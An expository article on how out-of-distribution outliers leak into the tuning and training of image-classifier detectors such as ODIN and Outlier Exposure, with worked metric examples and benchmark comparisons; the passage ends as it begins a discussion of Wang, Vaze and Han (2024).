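# Leakage of out-of-distribution data into training, and what deployed systems will face instead

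## What out-of-distribution data is, and where it can enter an evaluation

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data comes from a different distribution than the one a machine-learning model learned to handle. Researchers call a model robust to OOD data if it either does its usual task correctly on such inputs or flags them as OOD. How far a test supports a claim of robustness depends on which OOD inputs the developers had already used for training or tuning, and the score alone does not show this.

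CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes, including automobiles and trucks. A classifier trained on its 50,000 training images assigns one of those classes to every input, even a photograph of a house number. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich note in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) that deep networks tend to attach high confidence to such answers. Suppose the classifier's maker therefore adds a detector that scores how foreign each input looks and flags those above a threshold. A customer then asks how often the detector will flag images that belong to none of the ten classes.

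The maker cannot test on everything that is not one of the ten objects, so they gather some images of house numbers, some textures, and perhaps some random noise, and report how many the detector flags. If they also used house numbers to build the detector, the reported figure largely measures how well it detects house numbers, which the customer may never encounter.

### In and out of distribution

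*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) defines test data as in-distribution when inputs X and labels Y have the same joint distribution P(X, Y) in training and testing, and as out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ. Whether data is OOD therefore depends on the training data. For example, images of house numbers are OOD for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 but in-distribution for one trained on house numbers.

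A joint distribution can change in more than one way. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), stays the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, when the training photographs had dogs on grass. Under semantic shift, that relation changes, typically because new classes appear, as when a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" is given a picture of a fox. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on uncertainty in neural networks, notes that some researchers reserve "OOD" for entirely new classes, while others include changes of style, context or domain.

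The classifier should label the dog in the raincoat correctly. Performing the original task well on inputs from a shifted distribution is called OOD generalization. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that no model can generalize to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to the training distribution. The fox belongs to neither of the classifier's two classes, so the useful response is to flag it, which is called OOD detection.

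*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes detection as a hypothesis test on a single input x. The null hypothesis is that x comes from the in-distribution P, and the alternative is that x comes from some other distribution Q from a family of candidates. The detector computes a statistic from x and rejects the null hypothesis when the statistic falls below a threshold. A developer has thousands of examples from P, but nobody can list all the candidates for Q, so every experiment covers only a few.

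One argument for why a developer would want outliers before the test comes from *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (2025). A network trained only to tell cats from dogs learns the features that separate them. If an airplane happens to have some of those features, the network may confidently call it a cat or a dog, even though it looks like neither. On this view, no amount of in-distribution training gives a classifier a reliable notion of "neither", and real outliers are a natural place to get one. The argument may be too pessimistic about practice, since detectors built on plain classifiers do work to a degree (figures follow below).

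Outliers also differ in how much they resemble the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) uses the usual definitions, in which near-OOD data comes from the same domain as the training data but from different classes, and far-OOD data comes from a different domain. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, a pickup truck from CIFAR-100, a sister collection with a hundred other classes, is near-OOD, and a house number is far-OOD.

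### Four meanings of one term

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, object to defining OOD data by any difference in distribution, the definition Tamang and colleagues use. They separate four meanings: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions.

Taken at face value, the names mean roughly the following for the ten-object classifier. A transformed distribution is the original photographs altered in some way, such as by blurring. One example is ImageNet-C, which Mukhoti (2023) cites in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*. It consists of photographs from the large ImageNet collection with artificial corruptions applied and their labels unchanged. A related distribution would be new photographs of the same ten kinds of object, taken with other cameras or in another country. The complement is anything other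 than the ten objects. A synthetic distribution is artificially constructed for the purpose, like random noise.

Farquhar and Gal reasonably worry that researchers will make progress in one of these settings and believe they have made progress on OOD data in general. In one experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 detector on eight sets of outliers: three of artificial noise or blobs, one of textures, one of house numbers, two of scenes, and the CIFAR-100 objects. This selection is broad by the field's standards, but every set falls under "complement" or "synthetic". Even a perfect score on all eight would not show how the detector handles images taken through a dirty lens.

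### Scoring a detector

Two metrics recur in this literature. Suppose a detector gives each input an OOD score between 0 and 1, higher for inputs that look less like the training data. Five photographs of the ten objects score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60. Four outliers score 0.25, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution input. Five photographs and four outliers make 20 pairs. The outlier at 0.25 outscores three photographs, the one at 0.50 outscores four, and the outliers at 0.70 and 0.90 outscore all five. The outlier therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.5 for chance.

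FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags by mistake when its threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the outliers. A lower FPR95 is better. With four outliers, the detector has to catch all four to reach 95%, so the threshold drops to 0.25. The detector then also flags the photographs at 0.30 and 0.60, which are 2 of the 5 in-distribution inputs, so FPR95 is 40%.

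This calculation follows Hendrycks and colleagues in treating outliers as the "positive" class. Other papers treat in-distribution inputs as positive. AUROC stays the same if the direction of the score is also reversed, but FPR95 becomes the share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. In the example, the detector must now accept all five photographs, the highest of which scores 0.60, so it also accepts the outliers at 0.25 and 0.50. This changes FPR95 from 40% to 50% on the same nine scores. Readers comparing FPR95 across papers should therefore check which convention each paper uses.

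A detector's measured performance can vary widely with the choice of outliers. The standard baseline takes the probability that a classifier gives to its top class, the maximum softmax probability, and treats a low value as a sign of an outlier. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues found that this baseline had an average AUROC of 89.3% and an average FPR95 of 34.9%. FPR95 was 14.4% for Gaussian noise, 28.8% for house numbers, 42.8% for textures and 47.6% for Rademacher noise, which takes only two values.

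A density model learns how probable each image is under the training distribution and treats improbable images as out-of-distribution. On the eight sets of outliers listed above, one such model had an AUROC of 100% for Gaussian noise, 52.4% for CIFAR-100 objects and 15.8% for house numbers. The last figure is far below chance because the model assigned higher probabilities to house numbers than to the photographs it had learned from. Far-OOD data is therefore not always easy to detect. The mean AUROC over all eight sets was 65.8%, but without the house numbers it rises to 72.9%.

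AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common outliers are, but that frequency matters to whoever has to handle the alarms. If one input in a thousand is an outlier, an FPR95 of 34.9% means about 349 false alarms for every outlier that arrives.

### The roles outliers play

Outliers can enter a detector's development and use at four points. *Auxiliary outliers* are part of the training data. *Validation outliers* help developers choose settings, such as a threshold or the weight of a term in the training objective. *Test outliers* are used to compute the reported score. *Deployment outliers* are those the system encounters in use.

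The same collection of house-number images can serve in any of these roles, and its role can change without anyone intending it. A forum post, *the true test dataset for a generalised task*, points out that developers who repeatedly tune against an OOD test set turn it into another validation set. The score then no longer measures performance on unfamiliar data, even though the images haven't changed.

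Outlier leakage is any use, before testing, of the test outliers or of data from their source. It is a special case of data leakage, which Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define as a spurious relationship between the input variables and the target that is an artifact of data collection, sampling or pre-processing. The relationship does not exist in the data that researchers want to make claims about, so leakage usually makes a model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields, and they regard this as a lower bound. In their case study of models that predict civil war, complex methods had seemed to beat logistic regression, a decades-old method, by a wide margin, but the advantage largely disappeared once they corrected the errors.

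They study science that uses machine learning as a tool and exclude research on new methods, which covers most OOD benchmarks. The definition still applies fairly naturally to OOD detection, where the target is whether an image is an outlier. If every auxiliary outlier comes from one collection, the way that collection crops or compresses its images predicts the target very well. This remains true in a test on more images from the same collection, but those traits predict nothing about outliers from other sources.

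The opportunity for leakage depends on what a method needs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, sorts detectors by whether they may retrain the model. For studying leakage, it is more useful to sort them by the outliers they may use, from the least demanding detector to the most.

| What the method uses besides in-distribution training data | Example | What has to hold for the score to carry over |
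|---|---|---|
| No outliers | Maximum softmax probability | The test outliers are about as hard as the deployment outliers |
| Validation outliers | ODIN, which rescales the softmax output and slightly perturbs the input | Settings that suit the validation outliers also suit the deployment outliers |
| Auxiliary outliers | Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain on a large set of outliers | What the network learns from collected outliers also applies to uncollected ones |
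| Unlabelled wild data | Training on a mixture of inputs gathered in deployment | Later inputs resemble the ones gathered |
| The test inputs themselves | Transductive methods, which fit to the inputs they must judge | The operator can refit in use, on inputs that arrive in a similar mixture |

Yang et al. (2021), in a survey of OOD detection and related fields, base their classification partly on the split between inductive and transductive methods. Work on generalization has similar categories, with increasing access to the test distribution. Tamang and colleagues list domain generalization, which has no access; domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled inputs from the test distribution; and transfer learning, which uses labelled ones.

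The order of the table is only a rough guide to the risk of leakage, because the risk also depends on where the outliers come from. Choosing two settings using validation outliers takes far less outlier data than training a whole network on auxiliary outliers. But the score from the tuned settings may well be less trustworthy if the validation outliers come from the test collection and the auxiliary ones do not.

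### Two averages

A detector's reported miss rate is the fraction of test outliers it misses at a fixed threshold. The miss rate that matters to a user is the fraction of deployment outliers it misses at the same threshold. Leakage lowers the miss rate on test outliers without lowering the miss rate on deployment outliers by the same amount.

Suppose a detector misses 30% of outliers of every kind. Its developers then train it on house numbers and test it on other house numbers from the same collection, and the miss rate falls to 5%. If house numbers make up a tenth of the outliers in deployment, and the training did nothing for the other nine tenths, the miss rate in deployment is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.5%. This is an improvement of 2.5 percentage points, compared with the 25 that the developers report.

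The assumption that training on one kind of outlier doesn't improve detection of others is the pessimistic extreme. A network trained on images of house numbers may also get better at detecting textures as outliers, and methods that train on auxiliary outliers rely on this. If detection improved equally for every kind of outlier, the reported 5% would also be right for deployment. Most of the dispute over leakage is about where a given method lies between these extremes.

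AUROC fits the same scheme, because one minus the AUROC is the share of in-distribution inputs that outscore an outlier, averaged over all outliers. This makes it easy to reweight. If the density model above received only house numbers and CIFAR-100 objects as outliers in deployment, in equal parts, its AUROC would be 34.1%, compared with its mean of 65.8% over the eight sets. FPR95 is harder to reweight, because its threshold depends on the outliers. When a paper lists an FPR95 for each set of test outliers, each figure uses a threshold fitted to that set, but a deployed detector has to use one threshold for all inputs.

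*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the same gap for generalization. When the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q differ, there is an extra error term beyond the ordinary error from learning on a finite sample, and low risk under P implies low risk under Q only if one assumes some relation between the two. For outliers, one rarely has grounds for a precise assumption. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise note that in real applications it may be hard to know in advance which outliers will appear.

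### Three questions that get merged

You can usually tell from a paper's methods section whether the developers used outliers, but the terms vary. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) notes that one group calls learning from outliers in other datasets "Outlier Exposure" and another calls it "background modeling", and that it closely resembles what a third calls semi-supervised anomaly detection. Using outliers is not a fault in itself, since anyone building a detector for real use should train on whatever helps.

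Outliers used in training may share a source with the test outliers, meaning that both come from the same collection or process, even if no example appears in both sets. Removing duplicates is therefore not enough. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study of tissue images that put different observations of the same patient into the training and test sets, although its claim was about new patients. Taking training outliers from one half of a house-number collection and test outliers from the other creates much the same problem.

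Test outliers may not resemble what a system will face in deployment, even if the developer keeps them strictly separate from the training outliers. Kapoor and Narayanan count this mismatch as a form of leakage, and give the example of an autism prediction study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. A benchmark with no near-OOD data has the same flaw. The definition of "outlier leakage" above is narrower and excludes such mismatches, because separating the data fixes a shared source but not an unrepresentative test, which requires better data.

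In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2020) doubted the usefulness of the common benchmark practice of treating one dataset as in-distribution and other datasets as OOD. They argued that the outliers of practical interest are those that differ in meaning within a specified context. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guerin et al. (2022) went further and questioned whether OOD detection is the right goal. A monitor is meant to discard wrong predictions, some of which occur on ordinary inputs, and they found that good OOD results can give a false impression of safety.

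Whether a detector saw outliers in training and whether its test score is informative about deployment are separate questions. A detector trained without outliers may score well on noise and textures but fail on pickup trucks. Conversely, suppose the only foreign objects a sorting line's camera ever records are empty trays and upside-down boxes. A detector trained on pictures of both, and tested on further pictures of both from the same camera, then has a score its owner can use.

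## Tuning detectors on the outliers they are tested on

Even a detector that never trains on outliers usually has settings, and developers often choose them by trying several values on outliers from the test collection and keeping the best. This leakage can account for anywhere from none to more than half of a method's reported improvement, although it seems like the mildest form because only a few numbers pass from the test outliers to the detector.

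### ODIN's fitted numbers

In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) proposed ODIN, a detector that works on top of a trained classifier. For an image x, the classifier computes a raw output f_i(x) for each class i, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities. The baseline detector thresholds the top probability. ODIN modifies this baseline in two ways.

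The first is a temperature T, by which ODIN divides every raw output:

S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

An ordinary softmax has a temperature T of 1, and raising T flattens the probabilities. At high T, the top probability depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest output and the others, which tends to be larger for in-distribution images. At low T, it also depends on the squares of those gaps, which have the opposite effect and make the two kinds of image harder to tell apart.

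ODIN also shifts every pixel by a small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the top probability. This raises the logarithm of that probability by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient over all pixels. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for in-distribution images, so the shift raises their scores more than outliers' scores.

ODIN then flags the image if its top probability falls below a threshold, which the developers set so that 95% of in-distribution images pass. They don't need outliers to set the threshold, but they have to set it again whenever T or ε changes.

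To choose T and ε, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 random images from each set of test outliers. They tried all 210 combinations of ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 and 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004, and kept the one with the lowest FPR95 on the held-out images. They treat in-distribution images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts. They then reported the score on the set's remaining images. Testing on separate images keeps overfitting to individual images from inflating the score, but the settings are still tuned to the collection that the test images come from.

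For a DenseNet, a common type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10, the search gave T = 1000 for all seven test sets and ε = 0.0014 for six of them. For the seventh, a set of patches cropped from the LSUN collection of scene photographs, the best ε was 0. For a Wide ResNet, another common type, the search gave a different ε for each of the five sets of photographs, between 0 and 0.0011. Some of these values, such as 0.0005, are not on the grid that Liang and colleagues describe, so the search for that network was presumably finer.

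The settings differed most for outliers from the same collection as the training data. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as outliers. The best settings for those 20 classes were T = 1 and ε = 0.0002, which is almost the unmodified baseline. For photographs from other collections, the same network needed T = 1000 and an ε at least ten times larger.

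*Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the original procedure produces one value of ε for each outlier dataset in the benchmark. A deployed detector needs a single ε, just as it needs a single threshold.

### How much the tuning was worth

ODIN cut the DenseNet's FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on patches cropped from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Liang and colleagues also tuned ODIN on one set of outliers and tested it on the others, to see how much the results depended on the tuning set. They concluded that the choice of tuning set "appears to be unimportant".

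This is mostly right for the DenseNet. The 4.3% stays the same with five of the six other tuning sets and rises to 6.6% with the LSUN crops. When ODIN is tested on the LSUN crops, its FPR95 is 8.1% if it was also tuned on them and 13.8% if it was tuned on any other set, compared with 39.3% for the baseline.

The Wide ResNet results are less reassuring. The table gives the network's FPR95, in per cent, on the five sets of photographs, with averages calculated from the figures Liang and colleagues report.

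| Test outliers | Baseline | ODIN, tuned on the same set | ODIN, tuned on another set (average of six) | ODIN, tuned on another set (worst of six) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 38.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 27.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 45.6 | 25.5 | 27.6 | 32.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 35.0 | 21.8 | 29.3 | 31.3 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 35.0 | 17.6 | 19.8 | 25.6 |
| iSUN (scenes), shrunk | 40.6 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 28.9 |

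On four of the sets, tuning on the wrong outliers reduces ODIN's gain over the baseline by about two points on average, or roughly a tenth. On the LSUN crops, it removes 7.5 of the 13.2 points, more than half. ODIN still beats the baseline in every case, so the leak exaggerated a real improvement. But the experiment included no outliers from CIFAR-100, the sister dataset of the training data. The loss could well be larger for someone who tunes on scenes and then meets outliers like those in CIFAR-100, because the best settings for the 20 held-out classes were so different.

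Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tuned much more of their system in this way. They trained a classifier together with a generator, a second network that made images near the edge of the training distribution. The classifier learned to be uncertain about those images, and a weight β controlled how much this uncertainty goal counted in training. They emphasized that this version needed only in-distribution training data.

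For each set of test outliers, however, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 of its images to choose among 21 values of β, two batch sizes and three learning rates. Each of the 126 combinations requires a newly trained network, so the classifier's weights depend on which outliers the test will contain. They also write that they report the best test result for each method, which suggests some further selection on the test images. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, their method raised the share of LSUN images detected from 14.0% to 39.1%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. They did not test settings chosen on one outlier set against another, so their results don't show how much of this gain would remain if the settings were chosen on different outliers.

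Hendrycks and colleagues describe both practices and say their own results are therefore not directly comparable. Their method, Outlier Exposure, trains on real outliers, but they used separate validation outliers early in the project to set the weight of the outlier term, which they fixed at 0.5 for all image experiments. In this respect, their protocol was cleaner than those of the two methods that don't train on outliers.

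### OD-test: adding a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, designed an evaluation called OD-test, in which the outliers used for tuning and those used for testing always come from different datasets. Each run uses a source dataset, which is the in-distribution data, a set of validation outliers and a set of target outliers. It has four steps:

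1. Train the method on the source's training images. This yields a family of possible detectors, for example a classifier with every possible threshold on its top probability.
2. Pick the detector in the family that best separates the source's validation images from the validation outliers.
3. Measure that detector's accuracy on the source's test images mixed with an equal number of target outliers, so that guessing gives 50%.
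4. Repeat for every permitted combination of datasets and average the accuracies.

They used seven image datasets, ranging from greyscale digits (784 numbers per image) to colour photographs 96 pixels square (27,648 numbers), and two kinds of random noise. For comparison, they also ran the conventional evaluation, which tunes and tests on the same outlier dataset. There are 46 pairs of source and outlier dataset, and 308 triplets of source, validation outliers and target, where the target must differ from the validation outliers. These counts match six sources with eight possible outlier sets each, excluding the pairing of CIFAR-10 with STL10, whose classes largely overlap.

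The simplest method tested was an ordinary binary classifier that learns to tell source images from validation outliers. It was almost perfect in the two-dataset evaluation, but on a third dataset its average accuracy fell to 68% with both network types tested. If the classifier still accepts 99% of in-distribution images, 68% accuracy means it catches only about 37% of the new outliers.

Shafaei and colleagues found that the two-dataset evaluation most overrated the methods with the most freedom to fit the validation outliers. They relate this to the bias-variance trade-off. Thresholding the top probability involves fitting only one number. If the validation outliers are house numbers, the threshold may be somewhat too high or too low for textures, but the underlying score is unaffected. ODIN has two more numbers to fit. A binary classifier has millions of weights, enough to learn quirks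 of the house-number dataset. Collecting more house numbers doesn't help it detect textures, because it has already learned the house-number distribution correctly.

ODIN did best on the high-dimensional datasets, where the methods' average accuracy ranged from 60% to 78%. Some of the errors may come from the threshold alone. OD-test requires each method to fix its threshold on the validation outliers, and a badly placed threshold lowers accuracy even when the score ranks images well. This would make a deployed detector less accurate without lowering its AUROC.

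The 68% also averages over pairings that no sensible developer would choose, such as tuning on random noise to catch unfamiliar objects. Shafaei and colleagues advise practitioners to use validation outliers that are as varied as possible. I therefore read the figure as evidence against the two-dataset evaluation, and as only a rough forecast of how a detector tuned on a broad collection of outliers would perform.

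### Selecting models on the test domain

Research on OOD generalization has the same problem. In domain generalization, developers train on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons of the same objects, and test on another, such as sketches. They must still choose a learning rate, a moment to stop training and any settings specific to the algorithm. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, observed that some papers did not say how they made these choices, which left open that they had used the test data. They compared three ways to do it:

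- *Training-domain validation* keeps back part of each training domain and picks the model with the best accuracy on those parts together.
- *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* trains with one training domain missing, tests on that domain, and repeats this for each of them. It then picks the settings with the best average.
- *Test-domain validation*, or oracle selection, picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out data from the test domain.

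Oracle selection corresponds to ODIN's tuning, and leave-one-domain-out is the closest to OD-test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept oracle selection as valid benchmarking. They label the results that use it and allow each algorithm only 20 queries to the test domain, one per choice of settings. Algorithms also may not use the test domain to decide when to stop training. Without some limit, they note, one could train on the test domain. Counted the same way, ODIN's search made 210 queries per test set, and the search by Lee and colleagues made 126. As an alternative to a query limit, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest adding random noise to each accuracy before the developer sees it, a technique from differential privacy.

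Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, covering nine algorithms and seven datasets. When they implemented it carefully, the standard method, which minimizes the average error over all training domains and makes no special provision for new ones, matched or beat the specialized algorithms. It averaged 85.7% accuracy on PACS, a dataset with four styles of picture, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result. On two other datasets of photographs and drawings, it averaged 77.4% against 75.9% (VLCS) and 67.5% against 65.5% (Office-Home). These gaps are small enough that differences in tuning could easily produce or hide them, but they don't measure leakage, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also used a larger network than most earlier work.

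*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that oracle selection can also favour algorithms with more hyperparameters and training tricks, because they have more freedom to adapt to the test data. Shafaei and colleagues found the same pattern among detectors.

Models selected without data from the test domain can do worse on it, though. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a large performance gap between selecting on the test domain and selecting on the training domains, and attributes much of it to spurious correlations. For example, if the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in every training domain but the relation reverses in the test domain, validation on the training domains favours the model that relies most on colour, which will do worst in the test. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*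 (2023) uses training-domain validation to prevent leakage but suggests that this may not be the best guide. Developers therefore have good reason to validate on some unfamiliar data, provided that it does not come from the test.

### Validation outliers from a separate set

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, which presents a benchmark for OOD detection in images, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) criticize ODIN and other earlier work for setting hyperparameters with test samples. For each in-distribution dataset, they provide a separate set of validation outliers, which must share no classes with the test outliers. Developers use these images to choose a detector's settings and which saved version of a network to keep. Each benchmark has only one validation set, so a method can no longer have different settings for each set of test outliers.

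Zhang and colleagues use different classes for validation and test outliers, but the validation outliers still come from the same image collection as one of the test sets. For CIFAR-10, they are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes, and the other Tiny ImageNet classes form one of the six test sets. For ImageNet, they are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, and the rest of OpenImage-O is one of the five test sets.

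ODIN's cross-tuning results give some idea of whether this matters. Three of the sets in the table consist of whole photographs shrunk to 32 pixels square: Tiny ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and LSUN and iSUN, which show scenes. When Liang and colleagues tuned the Wide ResNet detector on one shrunken set and tested it on another, FPR95 was only 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than when they tuned it on the test set itself. It was 1.5 to 2.4 points higher when they tuned on random noise, and 7.4 to 8.0 points higher when they tuned on the LSUN crops. Shrunken objects were thus almost as useful for tuning as the shrunken scenes in the test, so using separate classes did little to remove the advantage.

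It is hard to predict what makes two sets similar for this purpose. The cropped and shrunken LSUN images come from the same photographs, yet tuning on the shrunken images gave an FPR95 of 28.2% on the crops, well above the 21.8% from tuning on the crops themselves. Tuning on Tiny ImageNet crops, which are also cropped but come from different photographs, gave 28.1% on the LSUN crops.

OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 results on Tiny ImageNet therefore probably somewhat overstate the performance of methods with settings to tune, and its results on handwritten digits do so less. I expect the effect to be a few points at most for a method with two settings, but it could be larger for methods that use the validation outliers to choose between trained networks. Benchmark maintainers could measure the effect by retuning every method on validation outliers from an unrelated collection and checking whether the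 Tiny ImageNet scores fall more than the others.

Another option is to tune without any outliers. *Generalized ODIN* searches for ε using only in-distribution images. These give some indication of a good value because the perturbation tends to raise in-distribution scores more than outlier scores. This search could not have found that the best ε for the LSUN crops is 0, and a detector tuned this way might have scored worse on them than ODIN. Developers likewise cannot tune a deployed detector on outliers they have not collected.

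## Training on collected outliers that resemble the test set

Developers can also train a detector on outliers, and the standard method is Outlier Exposure. Its best-known experiment took the training outliers from the same collection as one of its test sets. Later experiments with a different collection suggest that most of the gain on plainly different outliers is real, but the gain on outliers that closely resemble the training data disappears.

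### The Outlier Exposure objective

Hendrycks and colleagues start with a trained classifier f, which gives an image x a probability f_c(x) for each of k classes. They then train it further to minimize

E_in[−log f_y(x)] + λ · E_aux[H(U; f(x′))]

E_in is an average over in-distribution images x with correct labels y. The term inside it is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability. E_aux is an average over auxiliary outliers x′, which need no labels. H is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U, which gives every class a probability of 1/k, and the classifier's output:

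H(U; f(x′)) = −(1/k) Σ_c log f_c(x′)

H is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, and with ten classes this minimum is log 10, or about 2.30. If the classifier gives an outlier a 91% probability of being a truck and 1% for each of the other nine classes, H rises to 4.15. Training therefore pushes the classifier to be confident about in-distribution images and to spread probability evenly across the classes for outliers. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count.

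The detector still uses the baseline score, which is the highest class probability. If training worked perfectly on an outlier, its score is 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a λ that barely changed classification accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 the error rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%. Their validation outliers were noise and altered in-distribution images, such as blends of two photographs and photographs cut into shuffled tiles.

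Detection improved a lot by the standards of 2018. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, average FPR95 over the eight sets of test outliers fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, and AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, FPR95 fell from 62.7% to 38.5%. The method also worked on text. For a classifier of newsgroup posts trained with Wikipedia sentences as auxiliary outliers, the false positive rate at 90% detection fell from 42.4% to 4.9%.

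Hendrycks and colleagues also reran the generator method of Lee and colleagues, which had originally tuned a separate network for each set of test outliers. With one network and default settings for all the test sets, the method raised average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6% but worsened FPR95 from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network on real outliers lowered FPR95 to 11.8%. The generator's original advantage may have come in large part from tuning on the test outliers, whereas real auxiliary outliers helped without that tuning.

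### Removing duplicates from Tiny Images

The auxiliary outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32×32-pixel images from the web. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of the same collection, so the classifier's training images, its auxiliary outliers and the CIFAR-100 test outliers all share a source.

Hendrycks and colleagues removed every Tiny Images picture that appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, so no test image was also a training outlier. But those two datasets contain only 120,000 images, about 0.15% of the collection. The rest almost certainly includes other pickup trucks collected in the same way as those in CIFAR-100. It presumably also includes more automobiles, so the objective would teach the classifier to be unsure about images it is supposed to recognize.

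Detection improved less for the CIFAR-100 outliers than for any other set of real images. Their FPR95 fell by about a third, from 43.5% to 28.0%, while it fell by roughly two thirds for textures and scenes and by five sixths for house numbers. If the shared source had inflated the results, one would expect detection to have improved more for CIFAR-100 than for the others.

In other experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on Places365 (scenes) or Tiny ImageNet (objects) and took the auxiliary outliers from ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. They first removed the images of the standard 1,000-class version, ImageNet-1K, and used some of the removed images as test outliers. The table compares test outliers with different relations to the other data and includes a set of textures for reference.

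| In-distribution data | Test outliers | Shares a source with | AUROC before (%) | AUROC after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | In-distribution and auxiliary data | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | Neither | 88.4 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | In-distribution and auxiliary data | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | Neither | 73.8 | 84.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | In-distribution and auxiliary data | 72.8 | 97.9 |
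| Tiny ImageNet | Textures | Neither | 70.4 | 98.5 |
| Places365 | ImageNet-1K | Auxiliary data only | 63.0 | 86.5 |
| Places365 | 69 other scene classes | In-distribution data only | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| Places365 | Textures | Neither | 66.6 | 91.4 |

A trait of an image source, such as how it compresses pictures, helps a detector only if the trait separates outliers from in-distribution data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs share the traits of Tiny Images, so learning those traits doesn't help a detector tell the two sets apart. Here, the auxiliary set can leak information about the test set only through the content of its pictures, for example if both sets show the same kinds of object.

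The ImageNet-1K outliers for the Places365 classifier are a cleaner test of whether a shared source increases the gain, because they share a source with the auxiliary outliers but not with the scenes. Their AUROC rose by 23.5 points, slightly less than the 24.8 points for textures, so there is no sign of an extra gain. The other scene classes, which share no source with the auxiliary data, hardly gained. Training on a general collection of outliers seems to help little in detecting those that closely resemble the in-distribution data.

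Tiny ImageNet is an exception. Outliers from the other ImageNet classes gained 25.1 points, and the shared source may well have contributed. But textures gained even more, so this result doesn't show an advantage for the shared source either.

Hendrycks and colleagues also applied Outlier Exposure to the density model described earlier, training it to give auxiliary outliers a lower probability than CIFAR-10 photographs. Detection of the shared-source outliers, from CIFAR-100, again did not improve the most. Their AUROC rose by 16.1 points, from 52.4% to 68.5%, compared with an average rise of 17.9 points. AUROC rose by 60 points on house numbers, from 15.8% to 75.8%, and by 14.5 points on each of the two sets of scenes, which started at about 75% and so had less room to improve.

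These comparisons can't rule out leakage, because the test sets differ in difficulty. Auxiliary data from Tiny Images did little to improve detection of CIFAR-100 outliers, but auxiliary data from another source might have done even less. Testing this requires changing the auxiliary set while keeping the test outliers fixed.

### Changing the auxiliary collection

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trained one set of networks with 300,000 random images as auxiliary outliers, which they credit to Hendrycks and colleagues, and another with YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million Flickr photographs. For every network, they used the classifier's largest raw output as the score, without converting it to a probability.

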